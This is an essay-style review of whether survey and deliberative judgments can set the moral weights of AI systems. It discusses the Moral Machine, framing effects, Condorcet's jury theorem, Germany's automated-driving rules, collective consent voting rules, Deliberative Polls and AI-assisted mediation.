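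LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that nobody can build a benchmark for ethics. They mention that labelling errors average 3.3% in some of the most popular machine learning datasets. Anyone can check the label on a photograph by looking at the photograph again, but a moral answer can be checked only against more opinions. They prefer to speak of a system's "values" because the word immediately raises the question of whose values they are.

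### Having a say, and going along with the result

One democratic argument for using survey distributions as moral parameters is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, so it seems unfair for a few programmers to impose their ethics on everyone else. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls this the procedural justification for building an AI on society's combined views.

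This argument can still hold if opinions change over time. An election result stands even if some voters regret it a month later, as long as they get to vote again. Framing effects are a bigger problem for the argument, because if a policy wins when the question mentions the people it saves and loses when the question mentions the people it kills, whoever wrote the question has in effect decided the result.

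A survey also lacks much of what gives an election its authority. The Moral Machine had no campaign or electoral roll, and its visitors had little reason to think that their clicks would bind anyone. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, argue that a law in a democracy can be legitimate without majority support if the public took part in the process that produced it, for example by electing the legislators. They still count public support as one reason in favour of a policy, but one that other reasons can outweigh.

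A second argument is practical. Awad and colleagues write that even if ethicists agreed on how cars should handle these dilemmas, their work would be useless if the public rejected the solution and refused to use the cars. Suppose driverless cars would save 1,000 lives a year, but an unpopular accident rule leads 5% of buyers to keep their old cars. That would mean about 50 more deaths a year, which could easily exceed the number of accidents in which the rule makes any difference. Even someone who thinks the public is wrong about children and pensioners would have to take those deaths seriously. But the argument doesn't show that the public is right, and an information campaign that changed people's minds would solve the problem equally well.

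The argument that surveys can predict public reaction depends on stable answers more than any other argument for using them. The survey has to predict how people will react years later to news of a real death, rather than to a drawing on a website. It also has to measure the relevant reaction. In an earlier survey that Savulescu and colleagues describe, 76% of participants said they would prefer cars to save the most lives. But participants rated their willingness to buy a car at 50 out of 100 if it protected its passengers and 19 if it would sacrifice them. A manufacturer who relied on the 76% would have overestimated demand for cars that sacrifice their passengers.

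### The reliability of many judges

People may also defer to a survey because they think that a crowd is more likely to be right than any one expert. Baum calls this the wise crowd justification. Its mathematical form goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician who published a theorem about juries in 1785. If n judges vote independently on a question with two possible answers, and each has the same probability p of being right, then

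P(majority is right) = sum of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), for every k above n/2

where k is the number of judges who are right and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of n. With three judges who are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³, or 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, slightly more often than a single judge. The table shows what happens with larger groups.

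| Judges | Majority right if each judge is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each judge is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 3 | 65% | 43% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% |
| 1,001 | All but about one time in ten billion | 0.07% |

Pooling many people's answers magnifies any tendency they have to be right or wrong. If a thousand people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is almost certain to be right. But if a misleading phrase in the survey question changes the answers of a quarter of those who would otherwise have been right, accuracy falls to 45%, and the majority is almost certain to be wrong.

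Random instability does far less harm than misleading wording. If every judge accidentally gives the opposite answer 15% of the time, accuracy falls from 60% to 57%, and the majority of a large enough crowd is still almost always right. The argument therefore holds even if people sometimes change their answers, as long as their errors have separate causes. Respondents who all read the same question don't meet that condition. If the survey's designer is as likely as not to choose a misleading phrase, the majority of a thousand respondents is right only about half the time.

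Extra wordings help more than extra respondents. Suppose each wording has a 70% chance, independent of the others, of leading most of a large sample to the right answer. A survey with one wording then has a 70% chance of being right, while a survey that takes the majority result across five wordings has an 84% chance.

All of this assumes that there is a right answer. Baum points out a tension between the wise crowd argument and the democratic one. Claiming that a crowd gets better results requires a standard of "better" that doesn't come from the crowd, since otherwise the claim is only that the crowd agrees with itself. But a developer who had such a standard could program it directly, which is what the democratic argument was meant to prevent. Without a standard, nobody can check whether p is above one half. Savulescu and colleagues note that belief in the inferiority of women was once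 almost universal. On such a question p was well below one half, and a bigger survey would only have made a wrong result more certain.

Some people trust a moral intuition more when it is shared across many cultures, as long as nobody has traced it to bias. This makes sense under Condorcet's jury theorem, because people who grew up in different societies are less likely to have absorbed the same prejudice. But people in the 130 countries that the Moral Machine team compared all answered the same forced choice, so their agreement can't rule out an error caused by the question.

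The theorem applies better to some of the work that chatbot raters do. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observe that raters usually judge whether an answer meets a criterion, such as being truthful or harmless, rather than report what they personally want. If the developer has defined the criterion in enough detail, a rater can be right or wrong about whether an answer meets it, and pooling many ratings can correct individual mistakes. The ratings don't show whether the criterion itself is a good one.

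### Prejudices that a good survey would measure accurately

Savulescu and colleagues think many Moral Machine visitors would have favoured their own ethnic group if the site had asked, since smaller studies with trolley problems found that people often put compatriots before foreigners, and that some discriminate by race, class or disability. They hold that such a preference should not influence policy, however strong it is. Nearly everyone would agree, and so already accepts some moral limit on what surveys may be used to decide. Better measurement doesn't help, because it would only record the prejudice more precisely.

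The same thing can happen in training data even when nobody asks about groups. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of raters who mostly fail to notice antisemitic tropes or rhetoric that excludes transgender people. If every rating counts equally, the few raters who recognise this material are outvoted, and the system learns that it is harmless.

John Harris, a British bioethicist whom Savulescu and colleagues quote, calls the Moral Machine study "useless". He finds it "outrageous in the extreme" that sampled preferences might determine who lives and dies. On this view, designers should rely on moral theory instead.

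Savulescu and colleagues reply that theory doesn't settle the matter either. In the standard trolley case, utilitarians, who want the best total outcome, would divert the trolley and kill one person to save five. Some deontologists, who think that certain acts are wrong whatever their results, would refuse. Strict egalitarians should presumably toss a coin, which gives all six people a 50% chance of survival. Philosophers also build and test their theories partly on their own intuitions about cases, which shift with framing too. Excluding the public would therefore replace the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few". This is a good answer to Harris's confidence in theory, but a weaker one to the charge that popular prejudice might lead to deaths, since two unreliable sources don't automatically correct each other.

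### Questions that have to be answered before the survey

A forced choice can also produce a preference that people would disown. In the experiment that added an option to treat everyone equally, about 80% of respondents chose it when asked about age. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think adding options would not fully solve the problem. Preferences are often constructed, so an answer is at best information about the reasons and values behind it. A developer who treats the answer itself as the target will preserve any errors made in constructing it.

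Baum illustrates how much can depend on the procedure with a review of 41 studies of how strongly people discount future gains and losses. The estimated annual rates ranged from −6% to infinity. At −6%, a benefit next year counts about 6% more than the same benefit today, and at an infinite rate it counts for nothing. The studies asked about different goods, such as money and health, but Baum attributes much of the variation to the methods. An AI that took its concern for the future from one of these studies could either conserve resources for later generations or ignore those generations completely.

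Inferring people's values from their behavior has the same problem. Baum imagines an environmentalist who likes to drive fast. A car that learned from her driving would speed, while one that learned from her questionnaire answers would save energy. Either could arguably reflect her real view. The choice also matters outside her car, because one study found that a driverless car's programming can change its energy efficiency per mile by 13%.

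Before measuring opinions, someone has to decide whose to include. About a quarter of humanity is under 15. Neither future generations, who will live with the results of today's decisions, nor farm animals can answer a survey. A car that learns only from its occupants leaves out the people who breathe its exhaust. Baum argues that designers can't leave this decision to the system, because any procedure for making it already includes some people and excludes others, as when men voted to give American women the vote.

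Someone also has to choose how to combine the answers. Condorcet found that majority voting can fail to pick a winner with as few as three voters. Suppose the first ranks three policies A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Then A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C by two to one, and C beats A by two to one, so choosing a policy requires another rule. The voting-based car from the first section avoids such cycles only because its model assigns every option a single score.

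Developers may choose a voting rule without realising it. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, other researchers have shown that the usual way of pooling many raters' comparisons in RLHF is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option a point for each alternative that a voter ranks below it.

These decisions undermine another reason for relying on surveys, that engineers would rather not make moral judgments themselves. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, conclude that combining people's views moves the moral question, often to where it is harder to see, rather than removing it. They are right that no survey is morally neutral, but neither are elections, and few people think elections are worthless for that reason. The objection is strong against designers who claim to have made no moral choices, but weaker against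 those who publish and defend their choices.

### Germany's Rule 9

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed an Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, whose 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, car-industry executives and a bishop. Its report (2017) contains twenty rules. Rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction by personal features, such as age, gender and physical or mental constitution, when an accident is unavoidable. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, though it says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". The rule adds that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who have no part in them.

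The commission based its rules on the principle that protecting individuals comes before all utilitarian considerations. The strength of public feeling is irrelevant to such a rule. Rule 8 adds that a choice between one life and another depends too much on the actual situation to be programmed in advance. A driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several others acts unlawfully but is not necessarily to blame. A court can consider the driver's circumstances afterwards, whereas a programmer has to decide beforehand for every such accident.

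The rules are a commission's recommendations, not a statute, but they show how a legal principle can override opinion. Rule 7 gives human life priority over animals and property, in line with one of the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine data, and Rule 9 leaves room for saving more lives. The rules conflict with opinion only on age, and how much they conflict depends on the survey. Rule 9 contradicts most of the choices that Moral Machine visitors made about age but agrees with the 80% who chose equal treatment when given that option.

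Awad and colleagues don't ask Germany to change the rule. They say that policymakers need not follow public opinion, but that those who give children no special status will have to explain why and should expect a strong backlash when a car kills children. This largely answers the is–ought objection, because they claim only that officials should know what people think.

LaCroix is not fully satisfied. He points out that three of the Moral Machine paper's authors also worked on the voting-based system, which uses the same data to make decisions. Whether the data inform decisions or dictate them therefore depends on how people use them after publication. Informing officials also requires giving them an accurate picture. A minister who sees only the forced-choice result will expect outrage over equal treatment, while one who also sees the other survey may expect most people to accept it. Awad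 and colleagues themselves argue that each method has its own biases and call for using a variety of them.

### A 70–30 split under three rules

Even perfectly stable survey results don't determine what to do when people disagree. Suppose that 1,000 times a year a hospital network has one kidney for two patients who are medically alike. In each case, one patient has young children and the other has waited longer. In a survey, 70% of people favor giving the kidney to the parent, and 30% favor the patient who has waited longer.

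If the network follows the majority, the parent gets the kidney in all 1,000 cases. Patients in the same position get the same treatment, and the network can tell them the reason. But the views of the 30% have no effect, and a childless patient never gets the kidney. No decision changes if support for parents falls from 70% to 51%, but if it falls another two points, all 1,000 decisions reverse.

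The network could instead follow the survey proportions, using a lottery that gives the parent a 70% chance. About 700 parents and 300 patients with longer waits would then get a kidney, and a 5-point error in the survey would change about 50 decisions instead of all or none. But the network would treat like cases differently, since two childless patients who have waited equally long could get opposite results on the same day. Its decisions would also match public opinion less often. A given decision would have a 58% chance (0.7² + 0.3²) of matching the view of a randomly chosen respondent, compared with 70% under majority rule. A lottery can be a fair way to decide between people with equal claims, but then the odds should be even, and here they depend on how many respondents favour parents.

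The third possibility is to look for a policy that most people can accept, even if it is few people's favourite. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, develop a theory of collective consent, which asks which options a society should permit. They give three reasons to rule an option out: too few people accept it, it comes at a disproportionate cost to a minority, or a clearly better option is available. Respondents rank the options and also say which of them they find acceptable. Under the rule that Dong and colleagues find most attractive for balancing majorities and minorities, a group of people who all find an option unacceptable can block it if

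size of the group / number of people who accept the option > 1 − share of all options that everyone in the group prefers to it

Suppose 100 respondents each accept only their first choice, with 30 favouring the longest-wait policy and 70 the parents-first policy. If the 30 try to block the parents-first policy, the left side is 30/70, or 0.43. The right side is 1 − 1/2, or 0.5, because they prefer one of the two options to that policy. Since 0.43 is less than 0.5, the parents-first policy passes. The 70 can block the longest-wait policy, because their left side is 70/30, or 2.33, and the right side is again 0.5. With only two options, the result is the same as under majority rule.

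A third option, a compromise, would give the parent the kidney unless the other patient has waited at least two years longer. If everyone finds it acceptable and ranks it second, the 30 prefer two of the three options to parents-first. The right side then falls to 1/3, so their 0.43 is enough to block parents-first. The 70 can still block the longest-wait policy, which leaves only the compromise.

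This outcome depends on answers that may be no more stable than any others. If just five of the 30 called the parents-first policy acceptable, the left side would fall to 25/75, which is exactly 1/3 and no longer above it, so the policy would pass. The list of options matters as well. If someone added an absurd fourth policy that the 30 like even less than parents-first, such as selling the kidney to the highest bidder, they would prefer two of the four options to parents-first. The right side would then rise to 0.5, and they would lose their power to block. Dong and colleagues describe a further step that keeps only the options acceptable to everybody, if there are any, so the compromise would again be the only one left.

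Options that nobody finds unacceptable are more common than one might expect. Dong and colleagues analysed 319 cases in which people ranked four AI responses to an ethical prompt and could flag any they found unacceptable. In 175 of these cases, at least one response received no flags. Flagging was optional, however, so some people may have found a response unacceptable without flagging it.

The researchers also tested their rules on weights from a kidney survey of 301 people, with 100 imaginary recipients as the options. In 37 of 60 trials, simple majority approval let through at least one recipient whom a minority should have been able to block. Nobody had asked the participants which recipients were acceptable, so the researchers counted a recipient as acceptable to a person if that person's weights gave the recipient a score above zero. A different cut-off might have given a different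 number.

Dong and colleagues assume that people answer truthfully, but a group that understood the rule could gain blocking power by calling every policy except its favourite unacceptable. Baum's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* addresses a wider risk by considering how people might change a society's combined values to steer an AI that depends on them.

### Giving surveys a smaller part

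Several positions give public judgments a limited role, between obeying surveys and ignoring them. The most developed is reflective equilibrium, which grew out of the "decision procedure for ethics" that the American political philosopher John Rawls outlined in 1951. People compare their considered judgments about cases with general principles, revise whichever has less support when the two conflict, and continue until the judgments and principles fit together. Savulescu and colleagues propose a collective version that combines survey results with ethical principles and people's actual behaviour. Public attitudes count for more on questions where reasonable people disagree than on those where ethicists largely agree.

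The Moral Machine's preference for people of high status would probably not survive this process. It conflicts with the principle that people have equal standing, and visitors themselves chose equal treatment when they could set a slider. It is harder to say whether the preference for younger people would survive. Harris, though hostile to the survey, once proposed a "fair innings" argument, which Savulescu discusses in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*. It holds that everyone should get the chance of a reasonably long life, which Harris originally put at around 70 years. This supports saving a child over an 80-year-old. Read strictly, though, it gives no reason to prefer the child to a 30-year-old, since neither has had 70 years. A developer who found the argument convincing would use a single threshold instead of a weight that declines steadily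 with age, and no average of survey answers would have suggested that.

Reflective equilibrium relies less on stable answers than direct use of surveys does, because it uses instability as evidence. If a judgment changes with an irrelevant word, there is less reason to count it as considered, so experiments on wording and order help decide which judgments to keep. Reasonable people disagree about how much weight to give age, which is a reason for public opinion to count for more on that question. Unfortunately, survey answers about age also depend heavily on the format.

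The method's main weakness is that it gives discretion to whoever does the balancing. Savulescu and colleagues warn that policymakers might pick the ethical theory that suits their existing biases, and a committee could discard inconvenient survey results in the same way. Baum doubts that more reflection always leads to better views. He cites the philosopher David Benatar, whose careful reasoning led him to conclude that having children is wrong. Humanity would die out if everyone followed that conclusion. Trials can partly test whether discussion with other people improves judgments.

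A referendum would leave less room for discretion. But Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu object in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making* that referendums often give coarse results that miss the reasoning behind people's votes. Their example is whether patients' responsibility for their own health should affect the care they get. A yes-or-no vote wouldn't show whether voters had smokers, mountaineers or both in mind.

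Surveys could also set limits on what a system may do, without choosing its policy. A developer might rule out any policy that a large majority finds unacceptable under every wording tested. Small framing effects would then matter only for policies near the cut-off for a large majority. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that some people's objections should count for more than others'. Copyright holders might be able to veto a model that reproduces their work, even if most users would enjoy it. For harmful content, developers could choose raters from the groups most at risk, or give all the weight to the person who objects most strongly. Under that last rule, a single erratic answer could decide the outcome.

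Finally, surveys could be used to break ties. Baum and Slavkovik divide a machine's moral decision into three stages: working out which considerations matter, deciding which options are permissible, and choosing among those options. Users' preferences can guide the last stage, as long as they don't override the moral limits set earlier. The kidney-exchange algorithm in the first section used its survey scores in a similar way. Errors in such scores cannot reduce the number of transplants in a given round of matching, but they can affect which patients get one.

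## Trials of deliberation

Many people who answer a survey about kidneys or driverless cars have never thought about the question before. Their answers might be steadier if they first learned about the subject and discussed it with people who disagree. Deliberative methods arrange for people to do both. Political scientists have tried them on national samples, with several days of reading and discussion. This is a much stronger treatment than the forced 15-second wait that did not protect philosophers from framing effects.

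### How a Deliberative Poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the Deliberative Poll in the 1980s to show what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it properly. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a large example, America in One Room, which brought 523 registered American voters to a hotel in Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019.

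NORC drew the voters at random from a nationally representative panel. They filled in a questionnaire, then received a briefing with arguments for and against 47 policy proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Experts with opposing views and an advisory committee had checked the briefing for balance. The organisers assigned the voters at random to groups of about 13, each with a moderator. The groups discussed each subject for 90 minutes and agreed on questions, then put them to a panel of competing experts in another 90-minute session. At the end, the voters answered the questionnaire again in private. A control group of 844 people from the NORC panel answered the questionnaire both times but got no briefing and had no discussions.

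A citizens' assembly also uses random selection, briefings and small groups, but its members have to produce a joint recommendation. British Columbia's assembly on electoral reform had about 160 members and met over several weekends. Deliberative Polls don't ask for agreement, so participants face less pressure to conform and researchers can see how each person's opinion changed. Poll participants' private answers could also go into a Bradley–Terry model like any other survey data, whereas an assembly is more likely to produce a rule in words.

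Republicans and Democrats in Dallas started at opposite extremes on 26 of the 47 proposals. After the weekend, the two parties' averages were significantly closer on 20 of them. Some positions shifted by as much as 40 percentage points, among Republicans on the toughest immigration measures and among Democrats on the most ambitious plans for redistribution. The control group hardly changed. According to NORC's *America in One Room*, Democrats' positive feelings towards Republicans rose by 13 points and Republicans' towards Democrats by 14.

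The briefing alone probably didn't cause these changes. Fishkin and colleagues point out that in earlier Deliberative Polls that separated the parts of the process, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. But the control group doesn't rule out every other explanation, because people who agree to spend a weekend debating politics may be more willing to change their minds than people who agree to fill in a questionnaire. A stricter test would recruit only people willing to attend and randomly choose which of them did.

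### Does discussion weaken framing effects?

The American political scientist James Druckman tested whether discussion reduces framing effects in *Political Preference Formation* (2004), using the disease problem and similar questions. Some participants discussed the problem in small groups in which everyone had read the same version. Others joined mixed groups, in which some members had read about gains and others about losses. Discussion in mixed groups reduced the framing effect and often eliminated it, but it helped much less in groups where everyone had read the same version.

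People therefore seem to benefit from seeing the facts described the other way, rather than from discussion itself. A survey can provide some of that benefit without discussion by showing equivalent cases side by side on one screen. No trial seems to have compared this cheap method with a group discussion of the same cases.

Deliberation may also introduce framing, because everybody reads the same briefing. If a briefing on kidney allocation describes how dependents would cope with a parent's death but gives waiting time only as a number of months, the discussion could start from a slanted account. Organisers reply that people with opposing views check the material. That should catch open bias, but a committee can only balance the arguments its members think of. Organisers could test a briefing's influence by having two committees each write a version and randomly assigning half the participants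 to each version.

Moderators can also influence a discussion by letting one person dominate or by summing up a disagreement unfairly. Because Deliberative Polls assign people to groups at random, researchers can check whether opinions in some moderators' groups shift in an unusual direction. Another option is to automate moderation. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) cites work by Gelauff and colleagues on Stanford's online platform, where participants rated discussions run by an automated moderator as highly as those run by humans on several measures, such as whether the group had considered opposing arguments. Those ratings measure participants' satisfaction, so they don't establish whether the moderator was neutral.

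### How long the changes last

For *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) questioned the Dallas participants again ten months later. They averaged each person's answers on the 26 polarised proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| Subject | Average before | Change after the weekend | Change from the start after ten months |
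|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | −1.17 | −0.34 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | −1.00 | −0.16 |
| Economy | 4.26 | +0.53 | +0.07 |
| Health care | 4.03 | −0.23 | −0.22 |
| Environment | 4.04 | −0.13 | +0.07 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | −0.27 | −0.09 |

About two-thirds of the overall change had disappeared. The rest seemed to disappear too when the researchers compared the participants with the control group over the same ten months. Only the small shift on health care was almost unchanged. The weekend still affected behaviour a year later, when the participants' voting differed significantly from the control group's. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this difference to greater political engagement.

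They argue that the return to earlier opinions doesn't undermine the method as a way of consulting the public, because a Deliberative Poll is supposed to record what people think when the arguments are fresh. Afterwards, people forget details and go back to their usual friends and news sources. This defence is reasonable if a government needs advice on one decision, but weaker for moral weights, which a system may apply for years. If respondents' weights returned to their old values within ten months, the system would be following a view that most of them no longer held. A developer could still prefer the weekend's answers as better informed, but would then have to defend them on that ground and not as what the public thinks.

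A later edition of the project, on voting and elections, produced more durable results. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* follow-up compares the answers that more than 500 people gave before the event, at its end and about three months later.

| Position | Before | After | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore voting rights to people leaving prison | 50% | 65% | 58% |
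| Oppose letting parties challenge voters' eligibility at the polls | 49% | 72% | 59% |
| Audit a random sample of ballots | 57% | 64% | 64% |
| Make chief election officials non-partisan | 49% | 54% | 54% |
| Use ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries | 44% | 53% | 49% |

Together, these five positions gained 59 points during the event and kept 35, or about three-fifths. That is a much larger share than the third that remained after Dallas, but the follow-up came after three months instead of ten. The lab, which runs Deliberative Polls itself, also reports only policy changes that were still significant compared with the control group, so the list leaves out any that faded completely. Changes in opinion on election procedures may also last longer because people hear fewer arguments about them in everyday life than about immigration.

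The Dallas results fit the settled dispositions account, which the General Social Survey panels supported. A weekend of discussion is a far stronger influence than anything in an ordinary survey, but most of its effect on policy opinions was temporary.

### Small groups and moral questions

Most Deliberative Polls are about policy, but Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019), in *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, studied moral questions with the audiences of two public events, 3,288 people in Buenos Aires and 582 in Vancouver. People in Buenos Aires rated how acceptable four actions were from 0 to 10, and how confident they were in their ratings. The actions included a late abortion and smothering the baby in the crying-baby dilemma. Groups of three then had two minutes per case to agree on a shared rating, or to write an X if they couldn't. Finally, each person rated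 the cases again alone.

In *How can groups make good decisions*, a talk about the experiment, Sigman and Ariely report that most of the Vancouver audience thought it acceptable to shut down an AI despite its feelings and wrong to select genes for cosmetic reasons.

Groups whose members started far apart agreed less often. Among groups with the same range of opinion, agreement was more likely if the middle member was about equally far from the other two. Agreement was also more likely if the middle member was confident and the others were not. Navajas and colleagues call such people "confident grays" and conclude that they act as mediators, because their initial opinions had the most influence on the group's rating. Members at one extreme moved towards the other extreme in their private ratings only in groups that agreed.

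One common objection to deliberation is group polarisation, the tendency of discussion to make groups more extreme. Psychologists have found it in discussions of race, gender equality and punishment. In Buenos Aires, the group's average private rating became more extreme in 41.1% of debates and more moderate in 42.5%. The moderating shifts were larger, at 1.49 points on average against 1.11. Averaged over all debates, the net shift was therefore only about 0.18 points towards the middle of the scale.

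Deliberative Polls may avoid some group polarisation by mixing people with different views, using moderators and not asking for a joint verdict. But the Dallas result on the two parties doesn't quite test for group polarisation, because parties can converge while the group as a whole becomes more extreme. Suppose Democrats rate a proposal at 8 and Republicans rate it at 4. If discussion moves them to 9 and 8, the parties are closer together, but the average has risen from 6 to 8.5. Evidence that parties converge therefore can't show that discussion leaves a moral weight where a careful individual would put it.

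The two-minute debates are also a very weak form of deliberation, and people who attend such talks are not a random sample. The control group was 98 students, with an average age of about 20, who did a short quiz between their two ratings instead of talking. Most of the Buenos Aires audience was over 35, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how much ratings change without discussion.

A group's verdict may also differ from what its members think in private. Researchers had people judge moral dilemmas alone, then in groups of four or five, then alone again. The groups accepted harming one person for the greater good more often than their members did alone, before or afterwards, so people hadn't been convinced by the verdict they had agreed to. *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* investigates why, using a statistical model that separates concern for consequences, concern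 for moral rules and reluctance to act. Groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals, but they cared as much about rules and were no more willing to act.

Recording the group's joint verdict would therefore give more weight to the number of lives saved than recording private answers after the same discussion. Replacing people with several AI models may not avoid the problem. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) found a similar shift when language models discussed dilemmas in groups, though apparently for different reasons.

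### Would a second panel reach the same result?

The middle member's influence suggests that a small group's verdict depends heavily on who is in it. If the public is evenly divided between ratings of 0 and 10, and every group of three adopts its middle member's rating, half the groups will choose 0 and half will choose 10. Researchers would learn almost nothing about the public from a single group, although the average over hundreds of groups would be close to 5.

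Larger events have the same problem in a milder form. If 523 people answer independently and opinion is evenly split, the margin of error is ±4.3 points. But people who spend a weekend in the same group influence one another, so their answers at the end are not independent. Statisticians adjust for this with the formula

effective sample = number of people / (1 + (group size − 1) × r)

where r is the correlation between the answers of people in the same group. If r is 0.05, groups of 13 reduce the effective sample from 523 to 327, and the margin grows to ±5.4 points. For a citizens' assembly of 40, the margin is already ±15.5 points before any such adjustment, so two assemblies drawn from the same public could easily have opposite majorities.

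Organisers reduce this risk with quotas, which make the assembly match the public on features such as age and education. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, tested which features matter to people. In two surveys, 1,727 British respondents repeatedly chose which of two imaginary assembly members would represent them better. For a general assembly, supporting the same party mattered most, ahead of age, region, gender and every other demographic feature. For an assembly on climate change, party again mattered most when the profiles mentioned both party and level of concern about climate. When the profiles left out party, sharing the respondent's level of concern mattered most.

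As with other weights from surveys, the same people might rank the features differently depending on which ones they see. The comparison is only rough, though, because a different sample saw the profiles with both features. The survey also asked about individual members, not whole assemblies. When Kalayci and colleagues asked what other attributes would help, respondents most often suggested ones related to how a person deliberates, such as listening and being open to other views.

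They then drew 250 panels of 40 people from their own respondents under each of several sets of quotas and measured how far each panel's mix of views on climate differed from that of the whole pool. With no quotas, matching the pool exactly would have meant giving an average of 3.8 of the 40 seats to people with a different level of concern. Demographic quotas left that figure unchanged, and adding quotas for party reduced it only to 3.6. Quotas for climate concern itself reduced it to 1.4. An assembly on kidney allocation could likewise match the country on age, sex and region but contain too many people who think that drinkers deserve lower priority. To prevent this, organisers would have to ask about that view before selecting the members. Like post-stratification, quotas can't correct for unmeasured traits, such as whatever makes some people accept an invitation.

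*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tests whether AI can simulate a deliberation, since repeating one with a new sample is expensive. It compares simulations with a Deliberative Poll that South Korea held in 2017 on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. Among real participants who took a side, 57.0% wanted construction to resume at the start, 59.3% after they had studied the material and 59.2% after a three-day session. The researchers built AI agents from real respondents' survey records and had them debate in groups of six. Support across the simulated panels started between 29% and 89% and ended between 31% and 49%, so every panel ended with a majority against resuming construction, unlike the real participants. Debating didn't consistently bring the agents closer to the real panel than having each one reason alone.

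### The Habermas Machine

An AI system can also help real people deliberate. In *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented a system that helps members of a small group write a joint statement on a question without talking to each other. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who argued that fair discussion makes political decisions legitimate.

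Each member first writes down an opinion. A language model uses all the opinions to draft many group statements. A second model, trained on earlier participants' ratings, predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the most promising. The members then rank these themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to draft revised statements, and the members vote again.

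The experiments involved more than 5,000 people in Britain. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and rated them clearer and fairer. Groups were less divided afterwards. Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure with a demographically representative British sample and got similar results. But 56% is a modest advantage, and the human mediators were other participants, not professionals.

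*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* reports that participants mostly felt they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. It also says that research on how such systems affect people's engagement is limited so far. The main objection is that the system looks for statements people will endorse, and a vague statement can win support by avoiding the disputed point. Everyone might accept that "age should play an appropriate role" in allocating kidneys, but a developer couldn't derive a weight from it. The system also uses its predictions to choose which drafts people see, so a minority whose rankings it predicts badly may never vote on the statement they would have preferred.

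The experiments measured how much people agreed but did not test whether they would still agree if the question changed. A direct test would give two similar groups differently worded versions of one question and compare the statements each group endorses.

### Choosing without knowing one's position

Another procedure aims to remove people's self-interest rather than inform them. John Rawls proposed that people choose principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they will be rich or poor. Weidinger and colleagues (2023) tried this with 2,508 people in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice*.

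Participants belonged to a group that harvested trees, where some members had better positions than others. They chose a principle for an AI assistant to follow, either helping the worst-off member or helping whoever would add most to the group's total harvest. Participants who didn't know their own position were more likely to choose help for the worst-off than those who did, and they mentioned fairness more often when explaining their choice. Neither their politics nor their attitude to risk adequately explained the difference.

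The researchers also asked participants to choose again once everyone knew how the assistant would affect them. People who had first chosen behind the veil were more likely to keep their principle, even when changing it would have benefited them. Few other studies directly compare how stable judgments are when they are elicited in two different ways. The result shows that people keep to choices made behind the veil despite self-interest in the short term, but not that they would choose the same a month later or with different wording.

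The veil of ignorance might help with a survey of surgeons and patients about donor lungs, since each group has an interest in the result. It would probably have less effect on the Moral Machine, because few visitors had a personal stake in which characters survived. Respondents behind the veil still have to understand the question, so its wording and answer options could influence their choices as much as before.

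### Deliberative Polls about AI

Meta has worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab on a series of Community Forums modeled on Deliberative Polls. In 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave. Majorities in each country accepted that a chatbot could use past conversations to improve its answers and could seem human, as long as users knew about it. A 2024 forum in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey covered AI agents that act for their users, and the lab published the results in April 2025.

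These forums show that the method works across languages and on technical subjects. They are less informative about moral weights, because participants judged separate proposals and didn't have to trade one good against another. Meta also decided what to ask about and what to do with the answers. Participants accepted these proposals on condition that users were informed, so a developer would still need to know how much support would remain if most users never read the notice.

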